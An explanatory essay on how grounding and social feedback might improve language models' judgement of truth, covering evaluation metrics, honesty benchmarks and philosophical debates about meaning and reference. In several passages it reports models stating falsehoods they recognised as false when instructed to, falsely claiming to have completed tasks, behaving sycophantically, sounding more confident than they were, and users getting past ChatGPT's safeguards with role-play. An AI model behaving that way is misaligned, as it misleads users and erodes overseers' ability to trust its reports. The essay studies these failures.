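# Can grounding and social feedback improve how language models judge truth?

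## What does it mean for a model to judge truth better?

Language models, the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text in reply. People consult them about medicine, law, history and the news, but the models produce falsehoods as fluently as truths. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Much of the research on remedies takes one of two approaches. Grounding ties a model's words to something outside the model, which may be documents, the outcomes of tests and events, perception, or a community's use of words. Social feedback has people or other models judge, correct or argue over what a model produces. Whether either approach improves a model's judgement of truth depends on what counts as an improvement, because "judging truth better" can mean several different things, and a model can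 get better at some of them while getting worse at others.

### How training works

To begin training a language model, developers cut a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model estimate, at each point, the probability of every possible next token. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns many facts this way because they help it predict text, but the penalty doesn't measure whether the text is true. If enough pages assert that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the model lowers its penalty by giving that continuation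 a high probability. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses this superstition as an example of the falsehoods that GPT-3, a leading model of the time, would repeat.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes outputs with a higher reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward approximates people's judgements of outputs. In other set-ups, the reward comes from a verifier, meaning anything that checks an answer independently of the model that gave it, such as a unit test for code. Either way, training reinforces whatever earns a higher reward. If a lucky guess earns some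 reward and "I don't know" earns none, the model learns to guess more often. So a score can rise after training without anyone being sure what has improved.

### Five things that people run together

Truth-evaluating ability is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, whatever the model's tone or readiness to answer. It is the ability closest to the ordinary sense of judging truth. To measure it, researchers give the model a mix of true and false claims and ask which are true. The hit rate is the share of true claims that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that it calls true. Researchers need both rates because a model that answers "true" to everything has a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. If the model gives each claim a probability instead of a yes or no, they can summarise its performance with the AUROC (area under the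 receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the claims, so becoming more assertive about all of them without changing their order doesn't improve it.

Truthfulness, by contrast, is how rarely a model states something false. The usual measure is the hallucination rate, which some researchers calculate as a share of all questions and others as a share of the answers given. The choice matters because a model can become more truthful either by knowing more or by answering less, and unanswered questions count only in the first calculation.

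Confidence is the probability a model states or implies that its answer is right. A model may state a number outright, or researchers can infer one from its token probabilities or from how often it repeats the same answer when asked repeatedly. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. To compute the calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and says "60%" every time has a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.24, because its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers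 from its wrong ones.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The abstention rate is easy to count, but it is almost uninformative on its own because it doesn't show which questions the model declined.

Convincing a reader, the last of these, depends on the reader as much as on the model. Experimenters show people a mixture of right and wrong answers and record how often people accept the wrong ones. Experimenters also need the acceptance rate for right answers, because a clearer or more polished explanation may raise both rates, which would mean that people had become more trusting but no better at spotting errors.

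### One model, three changes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and states 60% confidence every time. Its developers then try three changes separately. Change A raises the stated confidence to 90% without changing the answers. Change B makes the model decline 30 questions, 20 of which it would have got wrong. Change C raises the number of right answers to 80. For comparison, the table also shows the average result if the model declined 30 questions at random. The last column gives a net score, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 100. Declined questions count as zero.

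| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Change A (more confidence) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Change B (selective declining) | 50 | 20 | 30 | 71% | 0.30 |
| Declining at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 60% | 0.14 |
| Change C (more right answers) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.60 |

Change A raises only the model's confidence. The calibration error rises from zero to 30 percentage points and the Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33, while a trusting reader may well accept more of the 40 wrong answers than before. Real models can also sound more certain than they are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure.

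Change B is harder to classify. It adds no correct answers and loses ten. But the model kept 50 of its 60 right answers (83%) and only 20 of its 40 wrong ones (50%), whereas declining at random would have kept 70% of each. This is better self-knowledge, because the model now separates its right answers from its wrong ones to some degree, which the starting model, with its uniform 60%, did not do. A doctor or lawyer might value that more than a few extra right answers, but it is different from knowing more about medicine or law.

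Only Change C adds correct answers, but it can make calibration worse. If the model still states 60% confidence while getting 80% right, it is now underconfident by 20 points, even though its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20. Changes B and C both leave 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, so they would look equally effective if judged only by the hallucination rate per question.

Developers use net scores like the one in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without looking anything up. Graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. The newer model abstained less often and so gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, roughly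 the reverse of Change B. Whether users gained from this depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is surely too lenient for a question about a drug dose.

Ranking models by accuracy alone indicates which has the most factual knowledge, but not how each handles the questions it cannot answer, which is where hallucinations come from. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second by accuracy on AA-Omniscience.

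An evaluation of any proposed remedy should therefore identify which of these five properties it changed: truth-evaluating ability, truthfulness, calibration, abstention or persuasiveness. A method that halves a model's false statements may have taught the model something, or may have taught it to decline more questions. Distinguishing the two requires counting right, wrong and declined answers separately.

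### Truthfulness and honesty

Honesty depends on what a model "believes", unlike anything discussed so far. Evans and colleagues define three related properties. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. (In practice, they allow truthful and undeluded systems occasional mistakes.) A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Neither property is enough alone, since an honest system with false beliefs will sincerely misinform people, and a system with accurate beliefs can still state the opposite of what it believes.

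Evans and colleagues point out that a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements trivially satisfies all three definitions. This is Change B taken to its limit. They conclude that developers should try to raise both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it will state a given truth when asked for it.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI systems, for two reasons. An inspector can check a statement against the world without first working out what it would mean for a machine to believe something. Also, if training rewards a false statement and penalises dishonesty, a system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. Since nobody has a complete list of truths to check against, they propose avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an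 AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. This makes the standard workable, but someone still has to decide what is "unacceptably likely", and Evans and colleagues worry about political capture of whoever decides.

Measuring honesty requires some account of belief. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) use a behavioural definition, on which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms it when asked directly. They also tested whether such beliefs are consistent with one another, for instance whether a model that accepts "birds have wings" and "a blackbird is a bird" also accepts "blackbirds have wings". This definition avoids any claim about an inner life, but they acknowledge that question answering gives only a narrow view of belief.

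*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty using a similar idea. Each of its 1,500 items concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers gave the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example by having it write a press statement. Separately, they asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They measured honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Accuracy in this sense is close to what Evans and colleagues call being undeluded. A second language model extracted the claims, and the automated results agreed with hand labels for 150 examples 86.4% of the time.

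Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, on a scale from −1 to 1, so models trained with more compute tended to hold more accurate beliefs but contradict them more often. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation. The benchmark records a lie only when a model has a consistent belief, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so they have more beliefs to contradict. The benchmark also does not count evasion as lying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lying rate of ten prominent models, at 26.6% of items, but none of the leading models was explicitly honest on more than 46%.

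A later evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), also compared models' statements under pressure with their previously elicited beliefs, and its results for two small models support the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate than Qwen-2.5-7B (64% against 50%) but slightly less honest (56% against 60%). A model that knows more is not necessarily more honest, so giving a model more facts should not be expected, on its own, to stop this kind of false statement.

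These figures describe models from early 2025, but the problem persists. On the same test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models it had released over the preceding months. When instructed to assert that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids, the model identified the claim as false in its written reasoning, judged the request "low-harm", and complied. Honesty under instruction evidently doesn't predict honesty towards ordinary users either, because in Anthropic's simulated conversations with users, the same model falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than its predecessors and was less sycophantic (less prone to telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy).

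One difficulty with this procedure is that pressure may change a model's answer by changing its belief. Ren and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding prompts that offer new evidence. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a belief can shift. It used 995 questions that one model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, which counts as perfect confidence by the repetition measure. When misleading context was added, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In further tests, facts held up better when the model also answered related questions correctly. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on these well-connected facts and by 28.8% on isolated ones. Giving the same answer 30 times without such context is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep to it once documents or other speakers enter the conversation, as they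 do in both grounding and social feedback.

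## What do richer sociality and thicker contact with reality mean?

*Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) proposes both social feedback, which it calls "enriching sociality", and grounding, which it calls "thickening 'reality'". The proposals came from examining InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI developed from GPT-3 and released in 2022. The paper argues that a network that matches patterns in text may often produce true statements, but has no procedure for checking a claim against anything outside the text. A model trained only on European books from before 1500 would place the earth at the centre of the universe and would never look for the observations that Galileo made.

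### Four theories of truth in one model

Textbooks commonly list four theories of truth. Each gives a different condition for a claim to be true: everyone agrees on it (consensus), it matches reality (correspondence), it fits a wider system of truths (coherence), or it is useful (pragmatic). Munn and colleagues found elements of all four in how OpenAI built InstructGPT.

Pre-training, the initial stage of text prediction, resembles the consensus theory because whatever people have written most often becomes the most likely answer. They cite a model that often answered "America" when the right answer was Namibia, a rarer word in its training data. They connect coherence with perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, so it falls towards 1 as the model's predictions improve. After the words "All men are mortal.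 Socrates is a man. Therefore, Socrates is", InstructGPT gave "mortal" a probability of 99.12%, a perplexity of about 1.01 for that word. Perplexity matches the philosophical theory only loosely, because a superstition that thousands of pages repeat word for word also has a low perplexity, whether or not it fits with anything else the model produces.

Human feedback introduced the pragmatic and correspondence theories of truth. OpenAI told its 40 labellers, the contractors who compared the model's answers, to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Munn and colleagues read this as a largely pragmatic standard, one that puts usefulness first. But the labellers also know that objects fall and that unicorns don't exist, and they inevitably draw on that knowledge when ranking answers, so their rankings also reflect how well answers correspond to reality.

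On a fifth account, social constructionism, communities and institutions make truth rather than discover it, and powerful actors can coerce agreement. It therefore matters who chose the texts, who wrote the labelling instructions and whose feedback counted. No single theory governs the finished model. The developer gives each theory more or less weight to suit its own aims, including profit, a practice Munn and colleagues call the "operationalization of truth".

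All this is interpretation, and one could assign the stages differently (pooling the preferences of 40 people looks a good deal like consensus). In practice, correspondence had a limited role after pre-training, because contact with the facts came mostly through whatever the labellers happened to know or look up.

### "Two plus two equals"

In Orwell's novel *1984*, the Party can make people believe that two and two make five, a line so famous that the false sum often appears in text. Munn and colleagues sent the prompt "Two plus two equals" 100 times to each available size of GPT-3 and InstructGPT and limited the reply to one word. Among models without feedback training, larger ones answered "five" more often than smaller ones, in some cases about a quarter of the time. Replies to "one plus one equals" and "three plus three equals" varied much less, which suggests that the models were repeating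 Orwell's line rather than failing at arithmetic. Feedback training removed the error from every model but one. They gave ChatGPT only a few queries, but it never made the error, and it correctly answered "five" when they asked what the Party announced in the novel.

With 100 replies, a rate of 25% is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any small difference between models. The meaning of a reply of "five" is less clear. If a quarter of the passages that begin this way continue with "five", a model trained only to continue text does best by giving "five" a probability of 25%. So the test measures which words follow which, and provides little evidence about how well a model can judge truth.

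They went on to argue that the improvement from feedback can be "superficial rather than structural", a veneer that crumbles under scrutiny. Their evidence was that on the day of ChatGPT's release, users got round its safeguards by asking it to pretend, or to write a stage play. This shows that the effect of feedback depends on the setting, but not that the model had become no better at telling true from false. A model can write a falsehood into a play on request and still identify it as false when asked directly. Their later trial with GPT-4 also suggests this. When they told it to imagine being a "Cartesian devil" and prove that 2 + 2 = 5, it replied that the ordinary answer is 4, and then defined a new operation, n ⊕ n = n + n + 1, under which 2 ⊕ 2 is 5. To establish that the improvement is superficial, they would need to show that feedback doesn't change how a model ranks true and false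 claims, or that the ranking breaks down under role-play.

### Two remedies and where they come from

Munn and colleagues start from the idea that people correct their beliefs by dealing with one another and with the world. They reject the hope that a model could check everything against a single master database.

For the social half, they draw on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who used the term "triangulation" for a relation among "two speakers and a common world" (quoted in James, *Triangulating Triangulation*). The term comes from surveying. A bearing on a tower from one spot shows only that the tower lies somewhere along a line. A bearing from a second spot gives another line, and the tower stands where the two cross.

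Davidson used the idea partly to explain what a thought or a word is about. When someone sees a bird and says so, the causes of the remark include the bird, the light from its feathers and the image in the eye. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson*, he picks out the common cause of the attitudes of two speakers who can observe and respond to each other. Here that cause is the bird, because it is where their separate chains of causes meet.

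He also used triangulation to explain how anyone comes by the idea of being wrong. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out that argument step by step:

1. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have the concept of error, of things being otherwise than it takes them to be.
2. It can have the concept of error only if its experience and behaviour give it scope to apply the concept.
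3. They give it that scope only if it communicates, in a shared language, with another whose view of the same world may differ from its own.
4. So only a creature that has shared a language with another has the concept of belief.

Davidson also held that nothing can have beliefs without having the concept of belief, so on his view thought itself depends on language. Ludwig argues that Davidson never established step 3. A walker who thinks he sees a man on a hillside may come closer and see only a withered tree. He then has good reason to call his earlier belief false, without help from a second speaker.

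Munn and colleagues draw on Davidson's idea that people who observe a world together can reach consensus about it, and infer that truth is inherently social. Davidson's theory of triangulation doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It is a theory of how words get their meaning and how creatures get the idea of error, and Davidson himself insisted that a belief about a coin in his pocket is right only if the coin is there. Triangulation also involves an object that both parties respond to, which feedback on text usually lacks. When a labeller ranks two answers about antelopes, for example, there is no antelope for the labeller and the model to observe together.

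Their two examples of sociality in existing systems are modest. One is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples, such as images, and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The other is fact-checking by people and software together. The adversarial network is an odd pattern for truth-telling, since the first network is trained to produce output that resembles real samples, and such networks became famous for convincing portraits of people who don't exist.

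Munn and colleagues include thicker contact with reality as a check on the social account of truth. They admit that, taken to an extreme, the view that society constructs truth lets people deny any claim, as conspiracy theorists do. They therefore add post-positivism, which holds that people can test claims against reality even though they know it only partially and imperfectly. A finding that passes such tests is reliable but not certain. Their examples of contact with reality include a proposal by the computer scientist Yann LeCun to build models with a basic understanding of the physical world, and an agent that explores a virtual world and learns from its mistakes.

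Another example is a method that searches the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. This hardly counts as contact with reality. If the method assigns each statement a probability p of being true and its negation 1 − p, replacing every p with 1 − p reverses all the verdicts, but each pair still adds up to 1. This kind of consistency therefore can't be used to tell truthful verdicts from reversed ones, so some other information is needed. Of these examples, only the virtual world gives a model feedback from outside its own data, and that feedback is about a game.

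Munn and colleagues called the remedies promising but tested none of them, and they left open what kind of reality a model needs and how to represent it. They also doubted that changes inside the model would be enough. They wanted designers to shape the situation around it, tolerating less error in healthcare than in marketing copy and having models defer to other authorities when appropriate. Deferring is a form of abstention, so it would improve truthfulness without adding knowledge.

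### Perception, answerability and consequences

Researchers dispute whether text alone can connect words to the world. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argues that text leaves out too much, and arranges what a learner needs into five "World Scopes", each wider than the one before. It illustrates most of them with the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

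| Scope | What the learner has | Condition for entry | What the learner can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | Curated collections of text | None given | "Orange", "baseball" and "banana" are nouns for things one can hold |
| 2. Internet | Text on the scale of the web | None given | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3. Perception | Sights, sounds, touch | It cannot succeed without perception | How easily each object deforms |
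| 4. Embodiment | The power to act and see what happens | Nobody can list all its possible actions and their consequences | An orange handles like a baseball, but peels and can be eaten like a banana |
| 5. Social | Dealings with people | It cannot reach its goals without cooperating with a person | "BULL" painted on a fence warns of an animal on the other side |

A chatbot doesn't enter the third scope by answering a question about a photograph if it could have answered without the photograph, and Bisk and colleagues warn that some supposedly visual tasks have this flaw. Nor does it enter the fifth by talking about social life, because by "social" they mean taking part. For example, a toddler tries out "You're so lame!" and learns from the reaction how the word affects people. Collecting majority opinions isn't social in this sense. They also object that dataset builders usually keep only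 the labels on which crowd workers agree, although the disputed cases still come up in use.

In this scheme, social learning rests on physical experience, whereas *Truth Machines* presents the two side by side. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) ties them even more closely, arguing that people's bodily experience takes place in an environment where others also live and act.

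*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) argues that language is grounded in the community of people who use it, through their participation in its norms. On this view, adding images or actions to a model would not be enough. A person who says "There is a tiger" is committed to believing it, to having a good reason for believing it, and to everything that follows from it, such as that there is a mammal nearby. If the animal turns out to be a large tabby cat, others can object, and the speaker has to defend the remark or take it back. A captioning program that outputs "tiger" for the right pictures conforms to a norm for using the word, but it does not participate in the norm as a speaker does, by treating it as a reason that one can offer, ask for and challenge.

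Studies of repair, the correcting and clarifying that goes on in conversation, suggest that people do this constantly. In one study he cites, about half of the attempts to communicate by infants between 12 and 18 months led to repair. Another, which compared several languages, found that people attempted repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

Schlangen argues that even a very accurate system would need to be open to correction, because a category like "weed" has no single correct set of norms for a model to find in the data. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes, and it chose vegetable. He asks that a machine maintain a coherent system of norms, explain itself in terms of them and respond to correction. Chatbots now do this readily, at least outwardly. They still cannot "suffer the consequences" of a false statement,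 so he assigns their commitments to the organisations that deploy them.

Silver and Sutton (2025) focus on another sort of consequence in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. In RLHF, a person typically judges an answer before anything has come of it, which they call human prejudgement. They argue that an agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which are signals from the environment that reflect the effects of the agent's actions, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results, or the measured strength of a new material. Human reports can also be grounded rewards. Someone who has eaten a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence, while an expert who rates the recipe on paper is prejudging it.

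They support their argument with a history much like the one about books from before 1500. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by experiment, and they argue that an agent without such contact with reality would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". As evidence that their approach works, they cite AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It saw about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof system. Formal proof is the most favorable case for their argument, because the proof system can determine whether each attempt is correct.

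For less clear-cut goals, Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent acts to maximise a reward, which a neural network computes from environmental signals according to the user's goal. For "Improve my fitness", the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the top level, the user's expressed satisfaction is used to adjust the network, changing which signals count and by how much. The scheme therefore brings back human approval, but users judge results instead of proposals. Silver and Sutton concede that this doesn't guarantee a perfect fit with what users want.

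### Where people and measurements disagree

The social and reality proposals work together when people's views differ and evidence can show which is right. When people agree on something false, they need contact with reality to correct it. Europeans in 1500 largely agreed that the sun moved around the earth, and hearing from more of them would not have helped. Similarly, the surveyor's formula gives no distance if both bearings come from the same spot, because b and sin(α + β) are then both zero. Two judges who learned the same error from the same textbook have much the same problem, however freely they talk to each other.

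A conversation can also be coherent without being accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) argues that consistent words and actions build a shared reality and form the basis of trust. He asked LaMDA, a Google chatbot, for its favourite island. LaMDA had never been anywhere, but it named Crete, and when he offered an alternative it stuck to Crete and praised the Palace of Knossos. He calls this answer bullshit, but observes that bullshit may be impossible to distinguish from reality if the model keeps it consistent. This does little harm when the subject is a favourite island, but the same consistency would make a false medical history more convincing.

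Measurements have the opposite weakness, because somebody has to interpret them. Ludwig's walker sees a man and then a tree, and the two sightings conflict only because the walker also believes that trees don't take root in minutes and that men don't turn into trees. Similarly, a user's resting heart rate may fall because the user has become fitter or has started taking beta blockers. Some signals from the environment are also forms of social approval. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals includes sales and "likes", and a false story can get many of both.

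Which side should prevail depends on the claim. A community has authority over whether a tomato counts as a vegetable for tax, because that question is about how to use a word, but it has none over whether there is a tiger behind the speaker. Most questions people ask language models involve both word use and facts about the world. "Is this drug safe?" needs both trial data and a decision about how much risk "safe" allows, and feedback that merges the two into one score will teach a model to confuse them.

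### What an experiment could check

*Truth Machines* doesn't say what result would count against its remedies, but a crossed design would test them. Researchers could train four versions of a model on judgements of claims about physical objects. The judgements would come either from one judge or from two who can question each other, and the judges would either see only the model's text or also inspect the object. Researchers would then measure each version's AUROC on new claims about other objects. If sociality is valuable in its own right, a second judge should help even with text alone. If the triangle matters, the second judge should help most when both can inspect the object. Ludwig's hillside suggests also testing a single judge who can go back and look again, and who might do as well as two. The results couldn't refute Davidson, whose argument is about what it takes to have beliefs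 at all, but they would show whether his triangle is a good guide to training.

Bisk and colleagues came closest to stating predictions. A learner with hours of video should be able to tell whether a car will fit through a tunnel, but will probably fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown one. Testing this requires text-only models for comparison and unfamiliar objects, since models can now read the answer to the orange question in the paper. Bisk and colleagues reported in 2020 that text-only models still had trouble with a sentence about a driver who picks a compact parking space because "it" looked big enough, or small enough, where the adjective determines whether "it" is the space or the car. Two years later, Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA, which had learned from text, that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke",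 and then that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball. LaMDA correctly identified the bottle and then the violin as what broke. A few chats are thin evidence about understanding, but they show that a model can interpret familiar household accidents without perception, so such examples can't test for it.

For Schlangen, the useful comparison is between equally accurate models. A challenger would respond to each answer with either a sound objection or a bad one. A model that participates in norms should accept only the sound objections and revise any other claims they undermine. For example, if the tiger was actually a tabby, the model should withdraw "there is a wild animal" but can keep "there is a mammal". A sycophantic model would accept both kinds of objection, so counting only how often a model accepts correction would reward sycophancy.

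Silver and Sutton's prediction is about questions that experts agreed on but got wrong. A model that learns from expert judgement should repeat the experts' error, while one that learns from consequences should sometimes avoid it. Comparing the two requires an outcome that was not used in the reward. For example, if a tutoring agent is rewarded for its students' Spanish exam results, researchers should also test whether the students can hold a conversation with a Spanish speaker, because better exam technique alone can raise marks.

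## How much about truth can a model learn from text alone?

To help a model judge truth, grounding and social feedback have to improve on what it already learns from text. Some linguists and philosophers argue that text alone cannot give a model's words any meaning, so its output would be neither true nor false. Others reply that words acquire meaning fairly easily, but even if they do, a model may not be able to tell which of its statements are accurate. Experiments suggest that models learn to separate many true claims from false ones by predicting text, although this ability is inconsistent and depends on what people have written.

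### The octopus and the replies to it

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Speakers usually communicate about things outside language, such as a window they want open, but the training data contain only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of such data would let a learner reconstruct the pairs.

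Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at finding statistical patterns but has never seen the islands or anything on them. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out, because A supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" to anything. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its reply, "You're not going to get away with this!",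 was no help either.

Today's chatbots answer such a plea sensibly, but that doesn't show that text alone is enough, because they have also had feedback training. They have also read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had read only the messages between two islanders. The argument also depends on what counts as form. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, could not learn to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which specify the output a function should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to use those tests has partial grounding as well as form. By that standard, the web contains a lot of partial grounding, such as lab reports, recipes with results and arguments about who turned out to be right. So even if their conclusion holds for pure form,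 it may apply to few real models.

The octopus could learn from the islanders' messages whether coconuts float, even though it would fail to pick a coconut out of a row of objects. But understanding what every speaker meant would not be enough to tell it who was right. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing what speakers intend to communicate with the facts, because speakers can be mistaken or lie.

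Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, deny that training data are mere form. They draw on externalism, the view that a word's reference depends on its history in a community rather than on what the speaker knows. Suppose the only thing Luke has read about the mathematician Peano is that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and Luke texts this to a friend. Gödel proved this, so Luke's claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name leads back through other speakers to Peano.

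A language model also gets the name "Peano" from people who used it to refer to him. The main question is whether this makes the model part of the community that uses the name, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. A sceptic might object that a speaker must at least intend to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that young children refer to things without thinking about reference or communities, so the intention required must be minimal, but they don't claim that models have even that.

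In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a model's internal states, which are vectors (lists of numbers), are about something in the world if they meet two conditions. They must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and they must have acquired the function of doing so through learning or selection. This function makes error possible. For example, a neuron that evolved to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when no edge is there.

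On their account, text supplies the information, because the people who write it deal with the world and their patterns of wording reflect it. In one study they cite, researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colour words, and it then produced good codes for related colours. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't give it the function of stating facts, since success depends only on which word comes next. They argue that RLHF can. When labellers reward truthful answers, the model acquires that function, so a false answer is a failure by the model's own standard.

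One objection to this last step is that the reward depends on what the labellers believe, so if they share a misconception, training rewards it. One could just as well say that the model's function is to produce statements that labellers accept. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a grounded system may not be accurate. They point out that a prey animal may often represent a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm harms it much less than a missed predator.

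Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of this but objects to picturing reference as a hook between one word and one thing. Nobody can inspect such a hook in another person's mind. People judge that someone is talking about Paris from how that person uses the name: whether they distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, answer questions, draw sensible inferences and accept corrections. (Accepting corrections recalls Schlangen's idea of participating in norms.) Rhee calls this whole pattern a referential profile, and argues that training turns the traces such profiles leave in human writing into stable numerical relations inside a model. The resulting reference, if it exists, is derivative and unlike the human kind. One advantage of the proposal is that researchers can examine a profile piece by piece. But a rich profile may contain errors. A model's profile of broken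 mirrors, for example, could easily include the false belief that breaking one brings seven years of bad luck.

A statement can be about the world without being accurate. "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" has to be about Peano to be false. If the replies to Bender and Koller succeed, they show that a model can make real mistakes instead of producing meaningless noise, but not that it can recognise those mistakes. That depends on how much a model can learn from text about which claims are true.

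### When the popular answer is wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models where text is most likely to mislead them. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and each is one that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The test looks for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because its training data make them likely. GPT-3 may have given one when it warned that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis, by reproducing a misconception in its training data. Its wrong answer to 1,241 × 123 was a different kind of error, because it came from not learning the data well enough.

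With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, its best result. A person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question answered 94% truthfully. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so the gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which made up 21% of GPT-3's answers and 87% of the person's.

Larger models generally gave less truthful answers. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models also gave more informative answers, so part of the drop in truthfulness could have come from saying more. But they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't decline to answer, and they did better than small models on control questions that had the same syntax but no misconception behind them. This suggests that larger models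 had absorbed people's misconceptions more thoroughly. GPT-3's scores call for some caution, because Lin and colleagues had tried out 437 of the questions on its largest version and discarded those it consistently got right.

TruthfulQA is now much weaker evidence than it once was. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) cite a 2022 follow-up in which truthfulness fell with model size and then rose again in still larger models. They also found that a little training could raise the score. Alpaca, a chat model from 2023, initially answered 39% of 164 held-out questions truthfully. After they trained it on correct answers to the other questions, it answered 74% truthfully, although the facts in the two sets were unrelated.

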